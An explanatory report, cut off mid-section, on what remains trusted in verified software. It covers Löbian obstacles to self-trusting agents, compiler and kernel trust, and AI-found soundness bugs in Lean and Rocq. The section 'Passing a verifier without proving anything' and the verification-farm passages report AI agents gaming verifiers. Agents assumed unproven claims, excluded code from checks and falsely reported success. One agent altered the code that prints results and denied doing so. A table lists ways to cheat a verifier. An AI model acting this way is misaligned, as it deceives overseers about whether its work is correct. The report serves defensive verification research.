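A descending chain of theories can continue forever, just as the integers 0, −1, −2 and so on do. Fallenstein and Soares report that there is an infinite sequence of theories, each of which proves only true statements and also proves a reflection principle for the next, limited to Π1 statements, which claim that every number passes some mechanical test. Because a consistent theory proves no false Π1 statement, a theory gets this limited principle by proving that the next theory is consistent. An agent can therefore approve rewrites indefinitely without any theory in the sequence proving its own consistency.

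Many safety requirements have the Π1 form. "At no time does the AI destroy the world" is an example if the environment is computable, because a program could then simulate the first ℓ steps for any ℓ and check them for a violation. "The button eventually gets pressed" does not have this form, because no finite number of steps can refute it: the button could still be pressed later.

Discounting brings some such goals within reach. Suppose later utility counts for less, by known weights whose sum is finite. The agent must show that a new plan's total is at least the fallback's. A test at a finite stage assigns the new plan the maximum utility at every step not yet counted, and the fallback zero. If the new plan is worse, its total will still be lower than the fallback's at some finite stage, so the comparison of the two infinite sums is a Π1 statement. The restriction still excludes an agent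 that does not care when its task gets done.

### Model polymorphism

Model polymorphism lets every generation use the same theory and the same rule for accepting updates. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the technique, which comes from Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* (2015), in HOL4. They began by proving reflection principles for an "inner" copy of higher-order logic defined inside the "outer" logic that HOL4 itself uses. Kumar and colleagues had already proved a soundness theorem, which says that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote a program that builds a model to match the outer logic, so that a statement φ is true in the model exactly when φ is true outside it. Together, the theorem and the model give "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ". The program has about 1,800 lines, with about 1,000 lines of supporting proofs.

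The model requires an inaccessible cardinal, which the outer logic assumes but the inner proofs may not use. This difference makes the result compatible with Löb's theorem, but it also means that the principle does not iterate. If the inner proofs may assume n inaccessible cardinals, one inside another, the outer logic needs n + 1 of them. Each generation can therefore assume one fewer than its parent, which gives the same descending chain as before.

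Model polymorphism replaces the fixed number n with a variable t. Let L(t) be the assumption that t nested inaccessible cardinals exist, and let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, together with any versions it leads to, behaves safely for t updates. Every version follows the same rule: install v only with a proof in HOL of

> X(v): for every t, if L(t), then Safe(t, v).

Fallenstein and Kumar's program proves a slightly weakened reflection principle for X(v):

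> if HOL proves X(v), then for every t, if L(t + 1), then Safe(t, v).

The conclusion requires one more cardinal than X(v) does. Löb's theorem would apply if HOL proved "if HOL proves X(v), then X(v)", but HOL proves only this weaker statement. The missing cardinal does not matter, because each update also leaves one fewer update to prove safe. Take an initial version v₀ whose code is safe, so that Safe(0, v₀) holds. To show Safe(t + 1, v₀), assume L(t + 1). Any version v that v₀ installs comes with a proof of X(v), so the weakened principle gives Safe(t, v). Every replacement is then safe for the remaining t updates, which makes v₀ safe for t + 1. This proves X(v₀), and v can use the same reasoning about its own successors.

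This method needs a stronger assumption at the end, because dropping the "if L(t)" from X(v₀) requires accepting L(t) for every t. A model in which this holds exists if there is a Mahlo cardinal, which is larger than the inaccessible cardinals needed so far but familiar to set theorists. The method also measures safety over a finite number of updates, so it suits requirements such as "never overwrite the file" better than open-ended goals. However, a successor could do more than Milawa allows. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest an extensible version of HOL that accepts a new checker if that checker proves only true statements, even when the old checker could not have proved all of them.

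Kumar and colleagues found the method hard to put into practice when they tried to build agents that use it in Botworld, a simple simulated world. In an interview, *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019), Kumar said that proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection was a massive undertaking. The team built much of the infrastructure they needed and learned what a prototype would require, but the interview includes no report of a finished agent.

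### Probabilities in place of proofs

The derivation of Löb's theorem breaks down if an agent assigns probabilities to statements instead of proving them. If □φ means "φ has a probability of at least 90%", condition 2 fails, because φ and φ → ψ can each have a probability of 90% while ψ has only 80%. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to probabilistic reasoning.

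Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a probabilistic reflection principle in 2013. If the probability a system assigns to a sentence φ lies strictly between two rational numbers a and b, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. Consider a sentence G that is equivalent to "the probability of G is below 1/2". If G's probability were below 1/2, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact, and hence to G. If it were above 1/2, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact, and hence probability 0 to G. Both cases are contradictory, so G's probability must be exactly 1/2. The principle then makes the system certain only that the probability is close to 1/2, which leaves open whether it is below, so no contradiction follows. Christiano and colleagues proved that probabilities with this property exist, but their proof gives no way to compute them. Fallenstein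 and Soares add that the procrastination paradox affects the system in almost the same form as it affects systems based on proof.

Logical induction, which MIRI researchers published in 2016, comes with an algorithm. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it has proved or disproved them, and revises those probabilities as it computes. It treats them as market prices and sets them so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This gives the inductor a kind of self-trust, in that its current probability for a statement, conditional on its later giving that statement a probability above 90%, is about 90% or more. Kumar told Creighton that logical inductors might solve the self-reference problem. However, these guarantees hold in the long run, with no practical limit on how long that takes, and they concern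 beliefs rather than the choice of a successor.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport address that choice. In their definition, an agent trusts its later self if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that self. They study updateless decision theory, which recommends the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy at the start, with an action for every possible observation. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, then for every policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it and has the same expected utility. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this unsatisfying because an agent that makes all its choices at once does no reasoning about its later self. This approach also conflicts with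 the Vingean principle.

The other version selects one action at a time, which allows the agent's choices to work against each other. Suppose it chooses twice between a red and a green button, and wins $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it chooses red now and wins $5 instead of $10. Such an agent would have a reason to modify itself. The first theorem for this version therefore assumes that such cases do not arise, which Demski and colleagues call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". They then replace it with narrower assumptions. One of these, "Faith in Joint Argmax", is that the agent expects leaving a later choice to its own optimisation to do at least as well as forcing any particular choice now.

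Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens their assumption about the agent's later choice by allowing that choice to fall short by an amount that disappears on average as the agent learns. It also replaces the requirement that the agent know every logical consequence of its beliefs with a condition on the agent's inductor. These changes make the theory more realistic, but it still mostly assumes that the agent is confident in its later choices. Löb's theorem no longer rules out that confidence, but the theorems so far do little to explain what would justify it.

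### Do real systems choose successors by proof?

One objection to this line of work is that nobody replaces one AI model with another because of a theorem. Developers train the new model, test it and compare the results. MIRI researchers concede the point. Fallenstein and Soares say that an agent that reasons about its environment through formal logic is unrealistic, and MIRI considers it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on proofs. A developer who is 99% sure from tests that a new model is safe does not violate Löb's theorem, and failing to prove a successor sound gives no reason to think it is unsafe.

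Fallenstein and Soares reply that formal logic suits reasoning about source code even if it is poorly suited to the physical world, so a self-improving system would probably use it wherever it needed very high confidence in a property of its next version. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), Amin argues for a practical version of this idea. A program that can rewrite itself is hard to verify because its behaviour can change while it runs. Amin proposes that each modification come with a proof, and expects progress in verification and language models to make this workable. If the required property and the checker stay fixed, the system only needs to have each new proof checked, and the Löbian obstacle does not arise.

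Fallenstein and Soares also expect similar difficulties outside formal logic. Their best evidence is the procrastination paradox, which requires only that an agent put enough trust in its successor's reasoning, and which has already appeared in a system based on probabilities. This evidence is suggestive, but one example cannot show that all probabilistic systems have the problem, and logical induction and the work of Demski and colleagues suggest that some might avoid it.

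The limit is firmest when a system's trust in itself rests entirely on deduction. Löb's theorem applies to any system that reasons in a consistent theory T satisfying the three derivability conditions. A more capable system can find proofs in T that a weaker one would miss, but it can't change which statements are provable in T. To accept its successor's theorems in advance, such a system has to give the successor a weaker theory, weaken the reflection principle as model polymorphism does, or rely on an assumption it has not proved.

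## What remains trusted when a program is verified?

To verify a program, engineers prove that a mathematical description of it meets a specification, a formal statement of what the program should do. But the program runs as machine code on a physical processor. The trusted computing base therefore includes the specification, the tools that turn source code into machine code, and the hardware, except where further proofs cover them.

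A proof about source code guarantees how the compiled program behaves only if the compiler translates the code correctly. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a small C function that stores 1 in x and 255 in y, then returns 1 if x is greater than y and 0 otherwise. Proving that it returns 0 is easy, but the version of the GCC compiler that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 translated it into machine code that returns 1. The program would have given the wrong answer even with a correct proof about its source code.

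### From intention to hardware

Errors can enter at each of these joints:

| Joint | What must be true | Usual evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intention to specification | The specification requires what people want | Review and tests |
| Specification to source code | The source code does what the specification requires | Proof |
| Source code to its formal meaning | The proof tool and the compiler interpret the language in the same way | Review and tests |
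| Source code to assembly code | The compiled program behaves like the source code | Tests, a verified compiler, or a check of each compiled program |
| Assembly code to machine code | The assembler and linker translate and join the pieces correctly | Tests, sometimes proof |
| Machine code to hardware | The processor behaves as its formal model predicts | Tests, rarely proof |
| Program to surroundings | The operating system, libraries and devices behave as the proof assumes | Mostly assumption |

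The formal meaning given to the source code must also be trusted, which is easy to overlook. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, translate cryptographic code from Rust into Lean, where people and AI provers prove theorems about it. Lean's kernel rechecks every proof, but the theorems are about the translated code. Other researchers had found that Hax, one of the two translation tools, changes the meaning of some Rust code, so Klaus and colleagues used it only for simple functions they believe it translates reliably.

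When two proofs that rely on the same description are combined, users no longer have to trust that description. *Granite* (2026) presents a method for verifying processor designs in Rocq. It compares a design with a description, about 700 lines long, of what the processor's instructions do and what they reveal to an observer. On its own, the hardware proof is useful only if that description is right. If a software proof relies on the same description, the two combine into a theorem about the software running on that circuit, and this theorem doesn't depend on the description being right. Users must still trust the models of memory and the outside world, Rocq's kernel, and the program that writes out the circuit in a hardware language. They must also trust that the manufactured chip matches the design.

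### seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and keeps programs apart. In 2009 its developers completed a proof in Isabelle/HOL that its C code does what an abstract specification requires. Slides for Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013), *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, give its size as about 10,000 lines of C and assembly code, with 200,000 lines of proof. The proof assumed that the GCC compiler was correct.

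Sewell and colleagues removed this assumption by checking the machine code that GCC produces for seL4, rather than verifying GCC itself. An automatic tool uses a formal model of the ARM processor to work out what the machine code does, then proves that this matches the meaning of the C code. If GCC made a mistake like the one with 1 and 255, the check would fail. This method, called translation validation, covers the linker as well as the compiler, and works for seL4 on certain processor types with suitable compiler settings. However, the check relies on two automatic solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR, which seL4's developers acknowledge provide less assurance than Isabelle/HOL and HOL4.

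seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the main assumptions that remain:

- About 340 lines of ARM assembly code, used mainly to enter and leave the kernel, are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code start the kernel in a valid state.
- The hardware works as the model predicts, and the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.
- Devices that can write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel. A faulty driver for such a device could break the guarantee, so it needs its own verification.
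- The developers identified every condition under which the kernel's own memory accesses behave normally. Isabelle would not notice if they had missed one.

The proof that secrets do not leak also assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow. The developers know this is false because the model leaves out timing, so a program might still learn a secret by measuring how long an operation takes.

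### CompCert

CompCert is a compiler for most of the C language, written largely in Rocq. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, describe its main theorem, which is roughly:

> If CompCert successfully compiles a program, and the program runs without undefined behaviour, then the assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the source code.

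Undefined behaviour covers operations to which the C standard gives no meaning, such as reading past the end of an array. If a program performs such an operation, the theorem gives no guarantee.

The theorem also does not cover the whole path from source text to machine code:

| Stage | Verified? |
| --- | --- |
| Preprocess the text and split it into symbols | No |
| Build a syntax tree | Largely |
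| Simplify the tree and add types | No |
| Check the types | Yes |
| Translate and optimise the program into abstract assembly instructions | Yes |
| Expand compound instructions, such as "copy this block of memory" | No |
| Print the instructions as text | No |
| Assemble and link the program with another compiler's tools | No |

Monniaux and Boulmé found no record of a bug in the verified parts of the CompCert compiler. Most of the known bugs were in the code that expands and prints instructions. In one offshoot of the compiler, the printer wrote "and" where the program needed "nand", which gives the opposite result for every bit. The proofs remained valid because they cover the instruction in the compiler's memory, before the printer turns it into text.

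A mistake in the description of the assembly language can be harder to notice. For several compound instructions, CompCert's description omitted a register that the instruction overwrites. This did no harm at the time, because CompCert never kept a needed value in those registers. But its developers could have added an optimisation that did, proved it correct against the faulty description, and produced a compiler that generates wrong code.

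Users can avoid some of the unverified parts. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a control system for nuclear plants whose developers compile its code with CompCert but use none of the compiler's unproved extensions.

Gernot Heiser, seL4's lead designer, argues against compiling seL4 with CompCert. The two projects use different logics, and nobody can be certain that they give C the same meaning. If the meanings differed for some expression, the compiled kernel could be wrong even though both projects' theorems were true.

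### CakeML and Thompson's attack

CakeML avoids this mismatch by defining its source language, compiler and processor models in a single system, HOL4. It also produces machine code directly, so it needs no separate assembler. Its developers used HOL4 to make the compiler compile itself:

1. They defined the compiler as a function, compile, in HOL4's logic. They proved that for every valid program p, the machine code compile(p) behaves like p, except that it may stop if it runs out of memory.
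2. They translated this function into a CakeML program c, with a proof that c computes compile.
3. HOL4 evaluated compile(c) by logical inference, which gave a particular piece of machine code, b.
4. By the theorem in step 1, b behaves like c. Running b therefore compiles programs correctly.

The result is a theorem about the exact bytes that users run. They still have to trust HOL4, the processor model and the definition of the language.

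This also helps against an attack that Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. An attacker changes a compiler so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password to that program. A second change makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles its own source code. After building this compiler, the attacker restores the original source code. Anyone who reads that source finds nothing wrong, but compiling it with the infected compiler produces another infected compiler.

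Proofs about source code offer no protection, because the source code of both programs is correct. seL4's translation validation protects the kernel, since a back door would make the machine code differ from the C code. CompCert offers only partial protection, because it is built with an ordinary OCaml compiler and relies on another compiler's assembler and linker to finish the programs it compiles. An infected version of any of these tools could add a back door.

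CakeML offers the most direct protection for a compiler, because HOL4 computes the compiler's binary from its definition without using an existing compiler to translate it. An attacker could still infect the compiler that builds HOL4, but the infected HOL4 would then have to accept a false theorem about the binary. That is much harder to arrange than making a compiler recognise a login program, and users can make it harder still by repeating the proof on a system built with a different compiler.

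### Where testers found bugs

Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. Each generated program has only one correct result, because it avoids the 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the C99 standard and its result does not depend on the order in which a compiler evaluates expressions. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs, and any difference meant that at least one compiler was wrong.

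Over three years, researchers testing compilers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, produced wrong machine code for some valid program without a warning. CompCert's errors came from its unproved parts. Their paper, as quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), says that CompCert had none of the optimisation errors they found in all the other compilers. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, they could no longer find any wrong-code errors in CompCert's development version.

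Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that run across several networked computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned incorrect results. Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, quotes their finding that the bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools, and the "shim layer" that connects the verified code to the operating system. Fonseca and colleagues also searched the verified protocols for errors for more than eight months and found none. A specification can also omit a needed guarantee. Lecture notes from MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems* give the example of requiring a system to carry out each request at most once.

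A test in 2026 gave a similar result for code that AI agents had written. Ten agents built lean-zip, a file compression library, and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is:

> for all data shorter than 2³⁰ bytes, and every compression level, decompressing the compressed data returns the original data.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent tested the library. The tester first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not assume the code was free of bugs. Sixteen programs fed unusual inputs to the library in 105,823,818 runs over about 19 hours. They found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs elsewhere.

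One bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports compiled Lean programs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes, but it computes this sum in 64-bit arithmetic, which wraps around to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. A 156-byte ZIP file can give its data size as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but lets the program write far more. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

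The other bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads ZIP files and has no theorems. The parser did not compare the claimed size of the data with the actual size of the file, so a tiny file could make the program request more memory than the computer had and crash.

The theorem would also hold for a "compressor" and "decompressor" that both return their input unchanged, so it does not by itself show that the library compresses anything. Other lean-zip proofs cover the compression format.

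### Passing a verifier without proving anything

An AI agent can exploit the same gaps to pass a verifier. Suppose a function must return a number at least as large as both its inputs, a and b, but the agent's code always returns a. This fails when a is 1 and b is 2, so the verifier rejects it. The agent could fix the code, or it could make one of these changes:

| Change | Why the verifier accepts the code |
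| --- | --- |
| Add the assumption "false" | Everything follows from a false assumption |
| Remove "the result is at least b" from the specification | The remaining requirement, that the result is at least a, is true |
| Require that a is at least b | The code is correct for the inputs that remain |
| Exclude the function from verification | The verifier takes the specification on trust |

Philipp (2026) reports two of these methods in *The Prover Is the Judge*. He had AI agents write security software in SPARK, a language whose verifier, GNATprove, must prove a list of claims about each program. When an agent could not prove some claims about an encryption scheme, it told GNATprove to assume them and reported success. Philipp noticed and changed the agents' instructions to forbid this. An agent then excluded many pieces of code from verification. He could not forbid exclusions completely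 because code that handles network connections needs them. In another system, AutoVerus, filters for such tricks rejected 12% of the candidate proofs.

An agent can also pass verification by mistake. Philipp's agents wrote a program for SSH, a standard for secure connections between computers, and swapped two of the values used to create encryption keys. GNATprove confirmed every claim, because the specification ruled out crashes and similar errors but did not define how to create the keys. The error became apparent when the program tried to exchange encrypted messages with OpenSSH, a widely used implementation. Tests written by the same agent might have missed it, since an agent that misreads a standard can repeat the mistake in its tests.

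### The zero-trust farm

In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, published in November 2026, Philipp assumed that any agent might cheat in these ways and that any solver might give a wrong answer. His project concerns Verus, a Rust verifier that turns a program and its specification into queries for Z3. Z3 is an SMT solver, which extends a SAT solver with arithmetic and other kinds of reasoning. Verus accepts the program if Z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every query, meaning that it found no way to violate the specification. Users therefore have to trust both Z3 and the translation into queries.

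Philipp calls his system a verification farm. AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs. A human decides what to build and reviews the specifications, but nobody reviews the code or proofs. For each certificate format, the work proceeds as follows:

1. Agents write a specification in Isabelle/HOL, prove that a checker based on it accepts only true claims, and use Isabelle to generate that checker's code.
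2. A human and other agents review the specification. The farm then freezes it, so the agents who implement it can report problems but cannot change it.
3. Separate agents write a faster checker in Rust and verify it with Verus, using a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle specification.
4. A modified solver writes a certificate for each answer, and the farm counts the answer only if the checkers accept the certificate.

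All but one of the formats have two checkers, whose soundness proofs depend on different tools. The format for queries about fixed-length binary numbers and floating-point numbers has only the Isabelle checker.

Each product comes with a trust manifest, a list of everything its users still have to trust. It includes any assumptions left in the proofs, unverified parsers, and the code that prints the result, with a reason for each. A separate tool searches the code for assumptions missing from the list. By Philipp's figures, the farm's own trusted code is almost 15,000 lines. About 5,100 of these are specifications and their copies, and most of the rest are parsers and the code that runs the checkers. This count excludes Isabelle, the compilers, and the part of Verus that interprets Rust, which users also have to trust.

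The agents collected 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages, and the farm certified all of them. Two checkers accepted 3,710, and the Isabelle checker for binary numbers accepted the other 16. Three of the packages are the fast checkers themselves, so their verification no longer depends on Z3's unsupported answers. The Isabelle checkers also approved the certificates, so the fast checkers' verification does not rest on their own approval alone. The other 17 packages are small examples from Philipp's work, so the result does not show how the farm would perform on other people's code.

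The farm also checks proofs from answer-set programming, a method for solving problems such as finding the cheapest configuration that satisfies a set of rules. In 15,693 runs of the solver clingo with proof output, 15,662 produced proofs that both checkers accepted. The other 31 produced no valid proof.

The project found defects in three proof checkers and five solvers. One query to Z3 required a set B that contains 0, has only members from {0, 1, 2, 3}, and has four members when combined with itself. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} is a solution, but Z3 returned "unsatisfiable". Clasp, the solver inside clingo, reported a solution as the best possible although it found a better one under different settings. Clasp's maintainers took no more than three days to fix the two defects reported to them.

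### Attacks on the farm

Philipp then tested the farm with deliberate attacks. The verified LRAT checkers again rejected every false certificate, and the check on the translation into queries stopped all 39 attacks on it. But he found six gaps in the surrounding tools and rules:

- Agents could not edit a frozen specification with their editing tools, but they could change it with ordinary shell commands.
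- The tool that searches for hidden assumptions missed one in a file with an unusual extension.
- It also missed an instruction to skip verification when the instruction was split across two lines.
- Tests that checked nothing still counted as passed.
- No rule required agents to run the check on the translation into queries.
- Someone could change the code that prints results so that it printed "VERIFIED" for a rejected proof.

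After Philipp closed these gaps, the same attacks all failed. He acknowledges that this does not show how the farm would handle new ones. He had first asked AI agents to devise their own attacks, but their safety guardrails stopped the experiment. By then, one agent had changed the code that prints results and reported that it had created nothing.

Independent reviews also found errors that the agents' own tests had missed. The specification for checking the translation failed four of its six reviews. In one case, two parsers interpreted a specially written name differently, and the farm certified a false query.

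Several weaknesses remain. The protective tools run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed. Almost all the agents use the same AI model, so a reviewer may misread a specification in the same way as its author. Philipp also knows of three bugs in the part of Verus that interprets Rust, each of which lets a false claim about a program pass. Z3's answer is correct and its certificate is valid, but Verus has sent it the wrong query. The farm's Isabelle checkers do not depend on Verus, but people rely on it to verify other programs.

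Freezing a specification protects it from changes but does not make it correct. The specification for the LRAT checkers, for example, requires only that they never accept a false claim. A checker with a hidden trigger that makes it reject valid proofs would meet this requirement, as would one that secretly copies its input to an attacker. Philipp built neither, but he concludes that only a review of the specification could prevent them.

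## What flaws have AI systems found in proof checkers?

In 2026, people working with AI systems found flaws in the kernels of Rocq and Lean and in Nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs. Several of the Lean flaws allowed a proof of False. None of the known Lean flaws was an error in the rules of Lean's logic. Exploiting them requires input that ordinary work does not produce, so they matter when the proof comes from an untrusted prover.

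In an early search, Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, to find seven bugs in Rocq's kernel and two in Nanoda. Sozeau and colleagues counted about one critical bug a year found in the Rocq kernel before then. Seven from one search is far above that rate, though the two counts may not use the same threshold.

The Lean flaws came to light between July and September:

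| Lean version | Release date | Who found the flaws | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.32.1 | 22 July | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | The kernel allowed stray variables in one kind of definition |
| 4.32.2 | 28 July | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | The kernel left part of a type definition unchecked |
| 4.33.0 | 10 August | Not named | Three further soundness bugs and one possible one |
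| 4.34.0 | 14 September | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | Two errors in the kernel and one in the runtime |

Hulin's flaw concerned opaque definitions, whose contents later proofs cannot use. The kernel already rejected ordinary definitions and theorems that contained an undeclared variable, but it did not check opaque definitions for this. According to Lean (2026), an attacker could exploit the flaw only with a program running in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

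### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by three and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture.

On 25 July 2026, Kumar, who had earlier helped to verify HOL's kernel, published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no "sorry" placeholders, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of Nanoda accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report, Joachim Breitner reviewed it, and version 4.32.2 came out the same day. The release notes for the other versions don't record when bugs were reported, so a one-hour fix may not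 be typical. Extracts from the postmortem by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, appear in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, on a links page by skybrian.

The flaw was in how the kernel handled nested types. For example, a tree can be defined as a label and a list of smaller trees, so the type "tree" appears inside the type "list of trees". To process such a definition, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. If the outer type takes a parameter that none of its fields use, the parameter disappears from the auxiliary type. The kernel checked only the auxiliary type, so it never examined what the user had supplied for that parameter. A malformed expression there could lead to a proof of False.

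Lean (2026) warned that the attack worked even against Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for untrusted proofs. Nanoda did check the neglected parameter, but the older version did not verify a type name in expressions that extract a field from a structure. This separate bug let through the malformed expression in the Collatz proof.

### Later fixes

Lean (2026) lists twelve changes in version 4.33.0 to make the kernel sounder or more robust, including the two July fixes. Of the other ten, three repair soundness bugs, one repairs a possible soundness bug, and six mainly add safeguards.

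One of the three bugs arose because the kernel did not always detect when a type might belong to Prop, Lean's universe of propositions. This bug could also make Comparator accept an invalid proof unless the user ran an external checker such as Nanoda as well. Another was that a user could choose a name that the kernel also used internally for nested types, which resembles the confusion between variables that Harrison described in HOL. The third was in Lean's module system. The release notes do not record who found the bugs or whether AI was involved.

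OpenAI's models then found three more ways to prove False, which Lean blocked in version 4.34.0. One involved the kernel's record of expressions it had already found to be equal. The kernel can accept a = b and b = c but fail to accept a = c. The old record grouped all three expressions together once the kernel had accepted the first two equalities, so whether the kernel then accepted a = c depended on which comparisons it had made before.

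Either answer alone was harmless, because a does equal c and a "no" meant only that the kernel had not recognised the equality. Getting both answers while processing the same definition was dangerous. For each new type, the kernel generates a principle for reasoning by recursion, much like mathematical induction for the natural numbers. The principle has a type, which specifies what it produces, and a rule for computing with it. A crafted input made the type and the rule inconsistent, which made False provable. The new record stores only the exact pairs that the kernel has compared.

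The second kernel error was in the test for whether an expression is a proposition. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so the kernel must prevent users from extracting data from a proof. If a user could extract the number from a proof that some number is below 5, one proof could give 0 and another 1, and since the proofs are equal, 0 would equal 1. The kernel applies the safeguard against extracting data only when it recognises that an expression is a proposition. When the test could not determine this, it returned "no" instead of rejecting the input, so the kernel did not apply the safeguard. Nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof.

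The third flaw was in the runtime, which counts the references to each object in memory and frees the object when none remain. The 32-bit counter could wrap around. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could make the runtime free memory that the kernel was still using, and use this to prove False. The repaired runtime stops counting when the counter is full and keeps the object in memory. The lean-zip tester had found a similar wrap-around error elsewhere in the runtime.

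### Where the mistakes were

Sorting the flaws by layer helps to show which precautions work against them.

| Layer | Known flaws in Lean, July to September 2026 | Could a checker with separate code and a separate runtime help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules of the logic | None | No, since it would implement the same rules |
| Implementation of the rules | Stray variables, unchecked parameters, unrecognised propositions, name clashes, the equality record | Yes, unless it repeats the mistake |
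| Runtime and compiled code | The reference counter, and the string function in which Trail of Bits found a mismatch | Yes |

The empty first row is mild evidence that Lean's rules are consistent, because a contradiction in them would be the most valuable discovery for anyone trying to prove False. But the AI systems may have looked mainly for coding mistakes, which are probably easier to find.

Lean's front end, which turns source text into definitions for the kernel, protects most users against flaws like the one in the Collatz case. It checks types itself and would have caught the malformed argument. An attacker has to send the bad definition directly to the kernel with a metaprogram, a program that builds definitions. Similarly, only deliberately constructed input triggers the three flaws in version 4.34.0. The Lean project advises that they matter for checking proofs from untrusted sources,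 but not for projects that only process their own code.

That distinction is less reassuring when an AI system writes the code. The same protection applies to ordinary proof scripts whether a model or a person writes them, but a model trained with rewards for accepted proofs could learn to write metaprograms that bypass the front end.

The kernel's design also affects how much there is to attack. HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL construct recursive types outside the kernel, from simpler definitions, so a mistake in the construction usually makes the definition fail. Lean's kernel handles recursive types itself, and the Collatz bug, the name clash and the exploit of the equality record all involved that part of it. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic post about the Collatz case, acknowledges that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, so a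 smaller kernel reduces the danger but doesn't remove it.

### Does an attacker need the same bug in every checker?

In March 2026, de Moura argued that to get a false proof past several independent checkers, an attacker would need to find the same bug in all of them. The Collatz proof shows that this is not strictly necessary, because each checker may accept the same false proof for a different reason.

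Some bugs are especially easy to combine. If the official kernel ignores part of a definition, an attacker can put any expression there without changing whether the kernel accepts the proof, and so needs only an expression that the second checker wrongly accepts. Two bugs that both affect the meaning of the final theorem might be much harder to combine in one proof.

Using an independent checker still made the attack harder. An attacker with only the Lean bug could not have fooled Nanoda. Nanoda's developers had fixed its own bug a week before Gopinathan reported the one in Lean, so anyone using its latest version would have seen the disproof fail. Slides from June 2026 (Lean, 2026) claim, more modestly than de Moura, that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. The record supports this claim, but agreement between two kernels is weaker evidence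 than disagreement because they may share a flaw.

In one of the flaws fixed in September, the official kernel and Nanoda both mishandled expressions when they could not determine whether these were propositions, so an attacker needed only one bug to get an invalid proof past both. Lean4Lean, Carneiro's checker, shared the official kernel's flaw in the Collatz case because its handling of recursive types was ported from that kernel.

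| Flaw in the official kernel or runtime | Nanoda | Lean4Lean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchecked parameter in nested types | Not affected, but older versions had a bug that an attacker could combine with it | Affected |
| Equality record | Rejects the false proof | Current version rejects the false proof |
| Test for propositions | Affected | Developers believe it is not affected |
| Reference counter | Not affected | Runs on the same runtime |

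If the developers are right about Lean4Lean, an attack that used only one of these flaws would have failed against at least one up-to-date checker. But an attacker who knew about several flaws might have combined them. For example, a proof that exploited the faulty test for propositions would have passed the official kernel and Nanoda, so the attacker would have needed another flaw only to get past Lean4Lean. Nobody has shown that a single proof could have passed all three.

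### Errors that occur together

In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write their own versions of a program and combining the versions' outputs by vote. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

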